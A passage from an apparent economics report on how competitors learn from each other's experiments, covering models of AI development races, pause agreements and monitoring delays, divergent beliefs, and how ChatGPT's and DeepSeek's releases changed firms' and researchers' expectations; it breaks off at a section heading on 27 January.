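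In Renault and colleagues' model, two players take turns deciding whether to test a project, and each sees whether the other tests but not the result. A player who has succeeded keeps testing for good. If B keeps testing, A can't tell whether B has succeeded or is persisting without success. If the results were public, A would know when all of B's tests had failed. When they are hidden, A must allow for the possibility that one succeeded, so A is at least as optimistic as after public failures and continues at least as long.

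Players also have a motive to bluff. A player whose tests have all failed may run another one to look successful, hoping that the other player will respond with a test of its own. The bluffer can then infer the result from the other player's later conduct, without running that test itself. Each player knows that the other may be bluffing, and if neither succeeds, they eventually stop.

Suppose a test costs 1, a success pays 10, and each test of a feasible project succeeds 20% of the time. Two players start out believing the project is 50% likely to be feasible, and each discounts payoffs by 10% between their own turns. With public results, they stop after five failed tests in total, although seven would be best for the pair. With hidden results, Renault and colleagues' theorems imply that they run between seven and thirteen in any equilibrium where neither player chooses at random, though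 such equilibria don't always exist. Secrecy can therefore offset free-riding, but it can also lead to too many tests.

Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues add the danger that a rival will publish first. In their model, two researchers look for a breakthrough, but an experiment may instead produce a mundane result or nothing. Either researcher can stop at any time and publish their best result so far, and whoever publishes first gets all the credit. A researcher with a mundane result must decide whether to publish it or risk waiting for something better.

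Suppose a mundane result is worth 1, a breakthrough is worth 8, each researcher has time for one more experiment, and a delay reduces a result's value by a tenth. The researchers initially believe there is a 60% chance that a breakthrough is feasible. The table shows the value of continuing for a researcher with one mundane result, if the rival also continues. Publishing immediately is worth 1, provided the rival doesn't publish at the same time.

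| What the researcher knows about the rival | 30% of experiments give a result, and 30% of results on a feasible project are breakthroughs | 70% give a result, and 50% of results on a feasible project are breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Has nothing yet | 1.03 | 1.34 |
| Has a mundane result | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Could have either | 0.94 | 1.09 |

When results are public, the researcher in both columns continues if the rival has nothing and publishes if the rival also has a mundane result. When results are hidden, the researcher must act on an average of the two cases. In the left-hand column the average is below 1, so the researcher publishes at once, even when the rival has nothing and both could safely have continued. In the right-hand column the average is above 1, so both continue even if each has a mundane result.

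Public results lead to more experimentation than hidden ones when a breakthrough is unlikely to be feasible, when breakthroughs are rare even if feasible, and when many experiments produce nothing. Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues think these conditions describe most scientific research. They solve the two-period case completely and prove that whenever public results lead to more experimentation over two periods, they also do so over more periods.

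The two papers differ because of what a player might fail to see. In Renault and colleagues' model, a rival can't take anything from the player, so a hidden result is either a failure that would have been discouraging or a success that does no harm. In Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues' model, a hidden result may be something the rival is about to publish. Secrecy may make companies release too soon if a modest early product can win most of the market, but not if only a real breakthrough is worth anything.

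### Hidden positions in models of an AI race

Several models of AI development also include hidden information, but the developers in them are uncertain about each other's positions and choices, and never learn whether the technology is feasible. These models therefore describe how developers respond to a rival's lead or its decision to slow down, but not what they would learn about their own projects from a rival's success.

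Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how investment in safety changes when developers don't know each other's capabilities. A simpler example, separate from that model, shows that knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose two developers are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong one always beats a weak one. When they are equally capable, if only one skips safety work, it wins, and if both or neither skip it, each wins half the time. A winner that skipped safety work may cause a disaster, which would make its prize worthless.

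| Chance of disaster if the winner skipped safety work | Overall risk, capabilities secret | Overall risk, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% |

When capabilities are public, developers skip safety work only if they are equally capable, which happens half the time. When capabilities are secret and the chance of disaster is 20%, all developers skip it, including strong ones that would have won anyway. When the chance is 40%, skipping safety work is too dangerous for a strong developer, which will probably win anyway. Only weak developers skip it, and they win only when they face each other.

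Developers also need to know whether a rival has stopped. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite this exchange and ask what would make such a pause possible. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Each advance by the leading firm also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the firms know the size of this risk.

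If the risk is high enough and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the firms don't race forever. At some point, a firm would stop if it expected its rival to go no further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so the technology never passes that point.

Stopping is riskier for a firm when its rival takes time to notice. Until then the rival keeps racing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger of a disaster continues. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing leads to disaster after one year on average, if their rates are yearly. A firm's position is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms stop at once, and 1.2 times if both race forever. If the firm stops first, its position is worth 0.7 times that profit if the rival never notices, and 4.7 times if the rival notices after a year on average.

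In this example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 years. Even then, both firms stop in other equilibria. When the delay is shorter, the firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first. The technology therefore advances somewhat further than it would without a delay.

Delay is a greater obstacle when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, the firms can still agree to stop on a fixed date, because waiting to see whether the other complies would take too long. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops first, so they race until a disaster occurs. If the delay is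 shorter than about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rival that is also willing will soon follow.

By this calculation, a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to keep. The figures assume an extremely high rate of disaster. If the danger were smaller, the firms would need more trust before either would stop.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down and speed up again at any time. Safety research progresses at a fixed pace, and there is no risk as long as neither firm's deployed technology gets ahead of it. Firms can keep to that pace if each threatens to race as soon as the other does. But a firm sees only what its rival has deployed, and the rival's internal model may be more advanced. The longer the lag between building a model and deploying it, the larger the lead a firm can secretly build before its rival responds.

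Fudenberg and Koh derive the longest lag at which firms can still keep to the safe pace. Suppose safety research progresses at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 15% and lowers its rival's by 8%, and that firms discount the future at 10% a year. The longest lag then depends on the yearly risk of disaster once the technology is ahead of safety research.

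| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest lag at which the safe pace can last |
|---|---|
| below 3.5% | none |
| 4% | 2.0 years |
| 5% | 6.6 years |
| 6% | 13.1 years |
| 7.5% or more | any |

Knowing about rivals' internal models matters most when the risk is intermediate, especially near the lower end of that range, where a lag of two or three years is enough to make the safe pace unsustainable. Firms race at lower risk even when they can see everything their rivals do, and secrecy does little harm at higher risk because each firm prefers the safe pace for its own protection.

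## When rivals hold different beliefs or read a release differently

In the models so far, competitors disagree only if they have seen different evidence. But two laboratories can study the same public release and still disagree, either because they had different priors or because they interpret the release differently.

### When only the priors differ

Suppose laboratory A puts the chance that a project is feasible at 50% and laboratory B puts it at 10%, and each knows the other's view. Both then see a result that they consider six times as likely if the project is feasible as if it isn't. A's odds rise from 1 to 6, a probability of 86%. B's odds rise from 1/9 to 2/3, a probability of 40%. A's odds are nine times B's both before and after the result.

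| Results of this kind | A's belief | B's belief | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| one | 86% | 40% | 46 |
| two | 97% | 80% | 17 |
| three | 99.5% | 96% | 4 |

The gap between rivals' beliefs widens before it narrows, so two laboratories can disagree more after a release than before it without either having made a mistake.

Because the ratio between the odds never changes, anyone who knows both priors and A's new belief can calculate B's new belief without knowing the evidence. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) proves this for any experiment whose likelihoods both sides accept. *Slow persuasion* (2019) tracks only one person's belief and uses the same relationship to calculate the other's.

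Outsiders can therefore check whether different priors explain a disagreement by comparing how much each laboratory's odds changed. If A's belief had risen to 86% and B's only to 15%, A's odds would have grown sixfold and B's by about 60%. Different priors can't explain that gap, so either the laboratories disagree about what the result means or one of them knows something else.

B's response should also depend on why A is optimistic. If A has private information, B should become more optimistic on learning how confident A is. Aumann showed in 1976 that people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once their beliefs are common knowledge. If A is more optimistic only because it started from a higher prior, B thinks A is wrong and learns nothing from A's decision to continue. The survivor's curse in Moscarini and Squintani's race therefore arises only if each rival believes the other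 may know more. In practice, B may find it hard to tell whether A's optimism comes from private information or a higher prior.

### Who experiments and who waits

If two firms disagree enough about the chance of oil, their beliefs can determine which one drills first. The theory left this open in the first example, where both firms put the chance at 50%. A firm that puts it below 40% won't drill without good news, so a more optimistic neighbour gains nothing by waiting for that firm to go first. A firm that puts it above 59% drills at once whatever its neighbour does, because a year's delay would cost it more than the neighbour's result is worth. But if one firm puts the chance at 45% and the other at 55%, either may go first.

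The same thing can happen in the basic model. If company A starts at 50% and company B at 10%, there is an equilibrium in which A works alone for up to 9.4 years and B joins only after a breakthrough. B would be barely willing to do the research if it were alone, but it estimates that its position is worth $1.21 million a year if it watches A and just over $1 million if it does the research itself.

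These calculations cover particular cases. No one seems to have found a general solution to the basic model, or to a race for a single prize, when players openly disagree about the prior. The closest work also changes at least one other assumption.

Das and colleagues model companies that share a prior belief but differ in ability. They predict that small oil companies in developing countries, which may be far behind a multinational in technology, will more often wait until the multinational has struck oil. An optimistic company resembles a more able one because both expect more from their own research, but a breakthrough removes only differences in belief, not differences in ability.

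*Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) allows openly different priors, but the players are colleagues who share what they produce. They work for two periods with a technology whose successes may be worth a lot or a little, and the chance of a success equals their combined effort. The first success reveals the technology's value.

Suppose a success is worth 0.4 to each colleague if the technology is good and 0.1 if it is poor, and effort e costs e²/2. By Bonomi's equations, an optimist who is 90% sure the technology is good makes an effort of 0.38 in the first period if their colleague agrees. If their colleague thinks the chance that it is good is only 10%, the optimist's effort rises to 0.47, because an early success would persuade the pessimist to work harder later. The pessimist makes an effort of 0.11, but would make an effort of 0.14 if paired with another pessimist.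 The optimist's extra effort outweighs the pessimist's reduction, so for a given average belief, the team produces more when its members disagree.

Disagreement can also make both sides want a test, because each expects the result to move the other's belief toward its own. Suppose A thinks a project is 50% likely to be feasible and B thinks 10%, and a test succeeds 60% of the time if the project is feasible and 10% of the time if it isn't. A expects the test to raise B's belief to 17% on average, while B expects it to lower A's to 39%. Alonso and Câmara review several models in which people gather more evidence for this reason. Millner, Ollivier and Simon, in *Policy experimentation, political competition, and heterogeneous beliefs*, find that governing parties may experiment more than they would if they were sure of staying in power, because what everyone learns narrows their differences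 with the next opponent.

Competitors have less reason to persuade each other, because a pessimist who changes its mind joins the race. In Dosis and Muthoo's example with a $100 million prize, firms stay out if their belief is below 15%. A result that raised A's belief from 50% to 86% and B's from 10% to 40% would bring B into the race, while A would work as hard as before. The optimist would therefore have the same reason as a firm in Choi's model to keep the result from its rival, though it might still show investors.

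### When a release has several explanations

The laboratories have so far agreed on the likelihood ratio, but they might disagree if a little-known developer released a model that performed almost as well as the best ones and said that it cost very little to train. The developer could have found a cheap method, trained the model on outputs copied from a stronger one, or used computing power that it hadn't disclosed.

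Before the release, A and B both thought there was a 20% chance that the developer had a cheap method. They also agree that a developer with such a method would have had a 60% chance of producing this release. They disagree only about how likely the release would have been without one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the release with a cheap method | 60% | 60% |
| Chance without one, by copying outputs | 5% | 30% |
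| Chance without one, by using undisclosed computing power | 5% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio for a cheap method | 6 | 1.2 |
| Belief afterwards in a cheap method | 60% | 23% |
| Belief afterwards in copying | 20% | 46% |
| Belief afterwards in undisclosed computing power | 20% | 31% |

A has good reason to revise its estimate of what such a model costs to build. B thinks copying is the most likely explanation, which would mean that it is cheap to follow a leader but not necessarily to overtake one. If the developer used undisclosed computing power, the release provides little evidence about costs. Observers disagreed in this way about DeepSeek's releases in 2025.

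A second release from the same developer might not help much. If the developer copied outputs once, it could do so again, so A and B shouldn't treat the two releases as independent evidence. They would learn more if an outside group repeated the training on computers it controlled, without using another model's outputs. Suppose both agree that this replication is 20 times as likely to succeed if the cheap method is real as if it isn't. A success would raise A's belief to 97% and B's to 86%. Replication also provided independent evidence for high-temperature superconductors.

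People's priors may also influence how they judge evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give the example of a study that finds peers strongly influence people. An economist who already believes this influence is small is more likely to blame the data or the method for the result.

### Why more evidence may not end the dispute

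Savage argued in 1954 that people who see enough informative evidence will eventually learn the truth, as long as they didn't rule it out at the start. They will then agree, however different their priors were. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on people knowing how often each kind of evidence would appear if a hypothesis were true.

In a simplified example of what can go wrong, laboratories A and B both start out believing that a new method has a 50% chance of working. They then watch a long series of public tests, in which the success rate settles at 70%. Before the tests, A was 99% sure that the rate would be 70% if the method worked, while B was almost sure that it would be 80%. Both expected a rate of about 30% if the method didn't work, but allowed a 0.4% chance that flawed tests would raise it to 70%.

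For A, the result is 99/0.4, or about 250, times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't, so its belief that the method works rises to 99.6%. B thought the result unlikely in either case. It had given only a 0.1% chance to a working method with a 70% success rate, so it now considers flawed tests four times as likely as a working method, and its belief falls to 20%. Another thousand tests wouldn't settle their disagreement, because both already know the success rate. They agree that about 70% of future tests will succeed, but A thinks this is probably because the method works, and B thinks it is probably because the tests are flawed.

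The general result of Acemoglu and colleagues is stronger than this example. In any case where two people who know the likelihoods would end up agreeing, an arbitrarily small doubt about the likelihoods can be enough to make both almost certain that they will never agree, even if they expect the same success rates. Each is nearly sure of learning the truth but thinks the other will probably fail to.

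In the main example that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, whether a small doubt has this effect depends on how quickly the probability people assign to a success rate falls as that rate moves away from what they expected. The final disagreement shrinks along with the doubt if the probability falls as fast as in a normal distribution, but a substantial disagreement can remain if it falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, where extreme values are less rare.

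When the doubt is small, people's beliefs also come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. The theorem therefore doesn't explain well why competitors disagree after seeing only a few releases. Those disagreements are more likely to come from large doubts, like the one about copying in the hypothetical release.

Doubts about likelihoods can also make evidence less convincing as it accumulates. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. Similarly, implausibly high scores on every benchmark might make rivals suspect that a developer had trained its model on the test questions.

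### How players who start out agreeing come to disagree

Players can disagree even when they share a prior, accept the same likelihoods and see the same public events. In *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, Bonatti and Hörner (2016) study players who see each other's accidents but not whether the others are using the risky technology. If there are no accidents, the technology may be safe, or the others may not have started using it.

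In the earlier example of breakdowns, a lone company would adopt a new production process if it thought the process was more than 22% likely to be sound. A company whose rival was already using the process would wait until that probability reached 37%. Suppose two companies both start at 30%, and neither can see whether the other has adopted the process.

Neither company can follow a predictable plan in equilibrium, because A would rather wait and watch for accidents if B were sure to start soon, but would do better to start at once if B were sure to start very late. Bonatti and Hörner show that in the only equilibrium for two players, each chooses a starting date at random. By their formulas, each company in the example has a 20% chance of starting immediately and a 43% chance of waiting the full 4.3 years, after which it would start in any case. Otherwise it starts sometime in between.

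Suppose nobody has an accident in those 4.3 years. A company that started immediately now thinks the process is 63% likely to be sound, while one that waited until the end thinks it is only 37% likely. The early starter has its own accident-free record, but the late starter knows only that its rival has reported no accidents, which might be because the rival wasn't using the process either.

From then on both companies use the process, and each knows that the other does. Further accident-free years raise both odds by the same factor, so the early starter's odds stay about 2.9 times the late starter's until there is an accident. The companies now behave like players with different priors, except that neither knows when the other began, so neither knows exactly what the other believes.

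Bonatti and Hörner note that American states adopted hybrid corn, tractors, computers and the heart drugs called beta-blockers at very different rates. This variation fits their model, but it is weak evidence that hidden experiments caused the delays, because states also differ in how much they stand to gain from a new technology.

When players make equal use of the technology at any given belief and learn about it from accidents, they are better off if they can see who is using it, because an early starter who has no accidents encourages the others to join. When they learn from breakthroughs instead, they do better if they can't see how hard the others are trying, because visible effort without success makes everyone more pessimistic.

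## How ChatGPT changed beliefs

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a chatbot called LaMDA, which had become famous that summer when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed it was sentient. In a New York Times report that December, Grant and Metz rejected this claim but wrote that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT, and that Google researchers had developed the core technology behind OpenAI's chatbot. Google therefore had little to learn from the release about whether such a chatbot was feasible. Its managers were still alarmed, and their statements in the first few weeks help to explain why.

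### Google's alarm

The earliest dated evidence comes from a Google staff meeting about a week after the launch. According to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022), employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that the company had similar capabilities but that mistakes would do it more harm, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean also said that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have".

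Dean's remark is about demand, but the employees were more worried about OpenAI's lead. 9to5Google (2022) reported that having similar technology in-house made them especially concerned about lagging behind. The executives' claim to have similar capabilities would be weak evidence by itself, because executives have a reason to reassure their staff. But Grant and Metz wrote much the same, and Lemoine had found LaMDA's conversation convincing months before the public could try ChatGPT.

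Later in December, Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had disrupted the plans of many teams in order to respond to ChatGPT. The main fear was for the search engine. Google earned more than 80% of its revenue from digital advertising, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads. According to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*, which summarises another New York Times report, Pichai also brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings about AI.

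Google was already losing ground in search advertising. The Economist's *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?* cites estimates that its share of the American market was about to fall to 54%, from 67% in 2016, while Amazon's had risen from 3% to 23%. The article argues that challengers such as Amazon did not threaten Google's existence but that chatbots might. In April 2023 Fortune (2023) wrote that a $162 billion business was at risk, and relayed a report of "panic" at Google after Samsung considered making Microsoft's Bing the default search engine on its phones. *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*, a letter written soon after the code red, took a calmer view, accepting that chatbots could disrupt the company's business but pointing to hurdles they faced.

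### A threat to the safe arm

In the basic model, search advertising would be Google's safe arm, but ChatGPT gave Google reason to doubt that its advertising income would last. A company in that position may start experimenting even if it is no more optimistic about the risky arm than before.

In the earlier example, halving a lone company's safe income from $2 million to $1 million a year lowers its cut-off belief from 22% to 8.7%. A company that puts the chance of success at 15% should therefore start the project once it learns that a rival will halve its income, even though its belief hasn't changed.

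This fits Google's position quite well if "success" means a chatbot that is worth offering to the public. Before ChatGPT, a Google chatbot would have competed mainly with Google's advertisements. Once OpenAI released a chatbot, those advertisements were at risk whether or not Google released its own.

Google also learned about demand from ChatGPT, and would have even if a university had built it. But Samsung could hardly have replaced Google's search engine with a university's experiment, so Google's alarm that Samsung might switch was due to competition.

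The release provided much less information about the damage a wrong answer could do, which was the concern Pichai and Dean had raised at the staff meeting. ChatGPT offered some evidence, because it quickly attracted a million users even though it mixed fact with fiction. In the model of breakdowns, a company grows more confident as its rival's new process runs without an accident. But OpenAI's experience was only a partial guide for Google, whose users expected reliable answers.

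Baidu, the Chinese search company, also had a business to protect. *Search War!*, an article about the chatbot-based search that Google and Microsoft announced in early 2023, notes that Baidu showed off its own language technology. A company may do this to reassure customers and investors, so it is weak evidence that Baidu had changed its mind about what was feasible.

### How the story changed in the retelling

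Some later accounts of the code red differ from the reports of December 2022. *Search War!* dates it to January. Goldman (2025), writing when OpenAI declared its own code red over Google's Gemini 3 model, recalled that Pichai had warned in 2022 that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search. This makes Pichai sound more certain than he does in the early reports. Grant and Metz attributed the code red to Google's management, and Pichai was reassuring at the staff meeting, though he may well have given the warning in private.

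### What AI researchers expected before and after

Surveys are better evidence of a change in belief because they record people's answers at the time. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. The second survey ended four months before ChatGPT appeared, and the third began ten months after.

The main question asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both tell respondents to think about feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

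*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the first results of the 2022 survey on 4 August 2022. Researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, barely earlier than the 2061 estimate from the 2016 survey. A later correction to the analysis moved the 2022 estimate to 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared the three surveys.

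| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents (17% of the people contacted), and the 2023 survey had 2,778 (15%). Of the 2023 respondents, 1,714 answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Among respondents who saw the same version of the question, Grace and colleagues found both shifts statistically significant (p = 0.0001 for tasks and p = 0.0052 for occupations).

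Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how strong the new evidence seemed to the researchers. In 2022 they gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies a chance of roughly one in three by 2047. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance by 2047, so the odds had about doubled, from 1:2 to 1:1. For someone who held the average view, everything that happened between the surveys therefore seemed only about twice as likely if such machines arrive by 2047 as if they don't. That is a likelihood ratio of two, compared with four for the impressive demonstration in the first section's example.

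Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, changed much less. Researchers expected 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved one year earlier. Respondents were also no more likely to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. The share who thought progress in their own area had sped up during their careers rose only from 56% to 60%. Researchers who had revised their view of AI as a whole had apparently not seen a comparable change in their own area.

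### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend heavily on how the survey asks for them. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a list of years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. In 2023, respondents given years put the 50% point for all tasks 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away. That difference is larger than the shift between surveys. But the wording can't explain the shift, because both surveys used both versions, and even 34 years is less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

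The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is stranger, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do nearly every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains it. Since respondents may not have a settled date in mind, the 13-year shift is better evidence of which way opinion moved than of how far it moved.

To calculate a single date, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

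The 2022 survey covered researchers who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. This probably had little effect on the results, because the 58% of respondents in 2023 who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. A gap between researchers educated in Asia and in North America existed in 2016, so ChatGPT didn't create it.

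### Whether ChatGPT caused the shift

Grace and colleagues don't attribute the shift to ChatGPT in the main text of their paper. They mention its launch only as part of "an eventful year". An earlier version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), also lists GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All of these came out before the October 2023 survey. GPT-4 was more capable than ChatGPT, so it may have been better evidence about feasibility.

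Long-range forecasts can also shift by many years without an event like ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)* describes a 2019 survey that re-surveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. It reports that the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2019 survey had only 524 respondents in all, so its results are less precise than those of the 2023 survey, but they are a reason not to read too much into a single shift.

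If ChatGPT did contribute, it may have done so without teaching researchers anything about the technology, because demand attracts investment and investment can bring a technical milestone closer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half the funding, half the research effort or half as much of several other inputs. Respondents thought each had contributed substantially. A researcher who saw investors rush towards chatbots could therefore expect high-level machine intelligence sooner for that reason alone, even though the question was about feasibility.

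Publicity may also have changed beliefs. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than humans. ChatGPT may have led some of the others to consider the question seriously for the first time.

Forecasting platforms can in principle date a change more precisely, because people update their predictions there continuously. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for human-level AI on one such platform, Metaculus, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Both figures come from after ChatGPT's release, so they show that forecasts kept moving earlier but not how ChatGPT affected them.

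### Whether beliefs moved far enough

AI seems to have reached one of the milestones in the surveys much earlier than researchers expected. In 2023, they predicted that AI would need about 27 years, until around 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. A survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Two years after ChatGPT, then, researchers had not moved their forecast earlier, and may have moved it later. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

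Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the panel, its experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

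| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
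| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

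Most of these results depend on how fast the best models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have been wrong on several rows at once. Some forecasts were accurate, including the common prediction that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

A few people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%. Even so, the scenario was closer than most forecasts, and it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

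Expectations were still changing in November 2026, when Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Attitudes may have changed too. The same month, Sandle (2026) described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, though the two surveys may not have asked the same question.

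Todd scored forecasts from 2025 onwards, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people reacted to ChatGPT. But these forecasters had seen ChatGPT and everything released in the two years after it, and most still underestimated AI progress. The researchers who in 2023 expected the mathematics milestone in the middle of the century had probably revised their beliefs too little as well.

The researchers' answers may still have been reasonable in October 2023, because AI progress had not yet sped up. Todd explains that it did so in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

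## How DeepSeek's 2025 releases changed beliefs

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which was unusually good at mathematics and programming. Four months later DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, which did about as well on such problems. Competing developers already knew that reasoning models were feasible, so R1 was news mainly because a Chinese company had built it, apparently at very low cost. People drew very different conclusions from this.

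### What DeepSeek released

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, with a technical report that gave V3's training cost. It then trained V3 further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and released the result as R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download and reuse R1, and users could see its reasoning, which was hidden in o1.

R1 was cheap to use: DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, 27 times as much (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Not all of that gap reflects a difference in costs, since OpenAI had few competitors in reasoning models and could set a high price.

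DeepSeek's other releases in 2025 were updates of these two models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score.

| Release | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 |
| V3, updated | 24 March 2025 | 136.5 |
| R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 138.5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 |

Each score has a margin of error of a few points, so V3.1 may have been no worse than R1. But DeepSeek clearly fell further behind during the year. OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days after R1, scored 141.0, less than two points above R1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored 154.0, more than nine points above V3.2.

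### What $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost of $5.576 million covered the computing for V3's final training run but excluded earlier research and trial runs. An account published in September 2025 put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 at another $294,000, for a total of about $5.9 million. Taboga compares this with estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

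Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* within days of the market's fall. He accepted the $6 million figure for DeepSeek's training run but rejected the popular comparison with the billions that American companies were spending. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and used most of its computing power for research and unreleased models. By this estimate, the training run cost less than 1% as much as the chips.

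How much a rival should learn from the $6 million figure depends on what it already has. A company with researchers and chips can treat the figure as the price of one more model, but a company considering entry must also pay for the laboratory, so its cut-off belief should hardly have moved.

Outsiders couldn't fully check the figure. Amodei noted that anyone could verify the model's size, but not how much text DeepSeek had trained it on. Taboga adds that analysts later doubted DeepSeek's account of its costs.

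### The fall on 27 January

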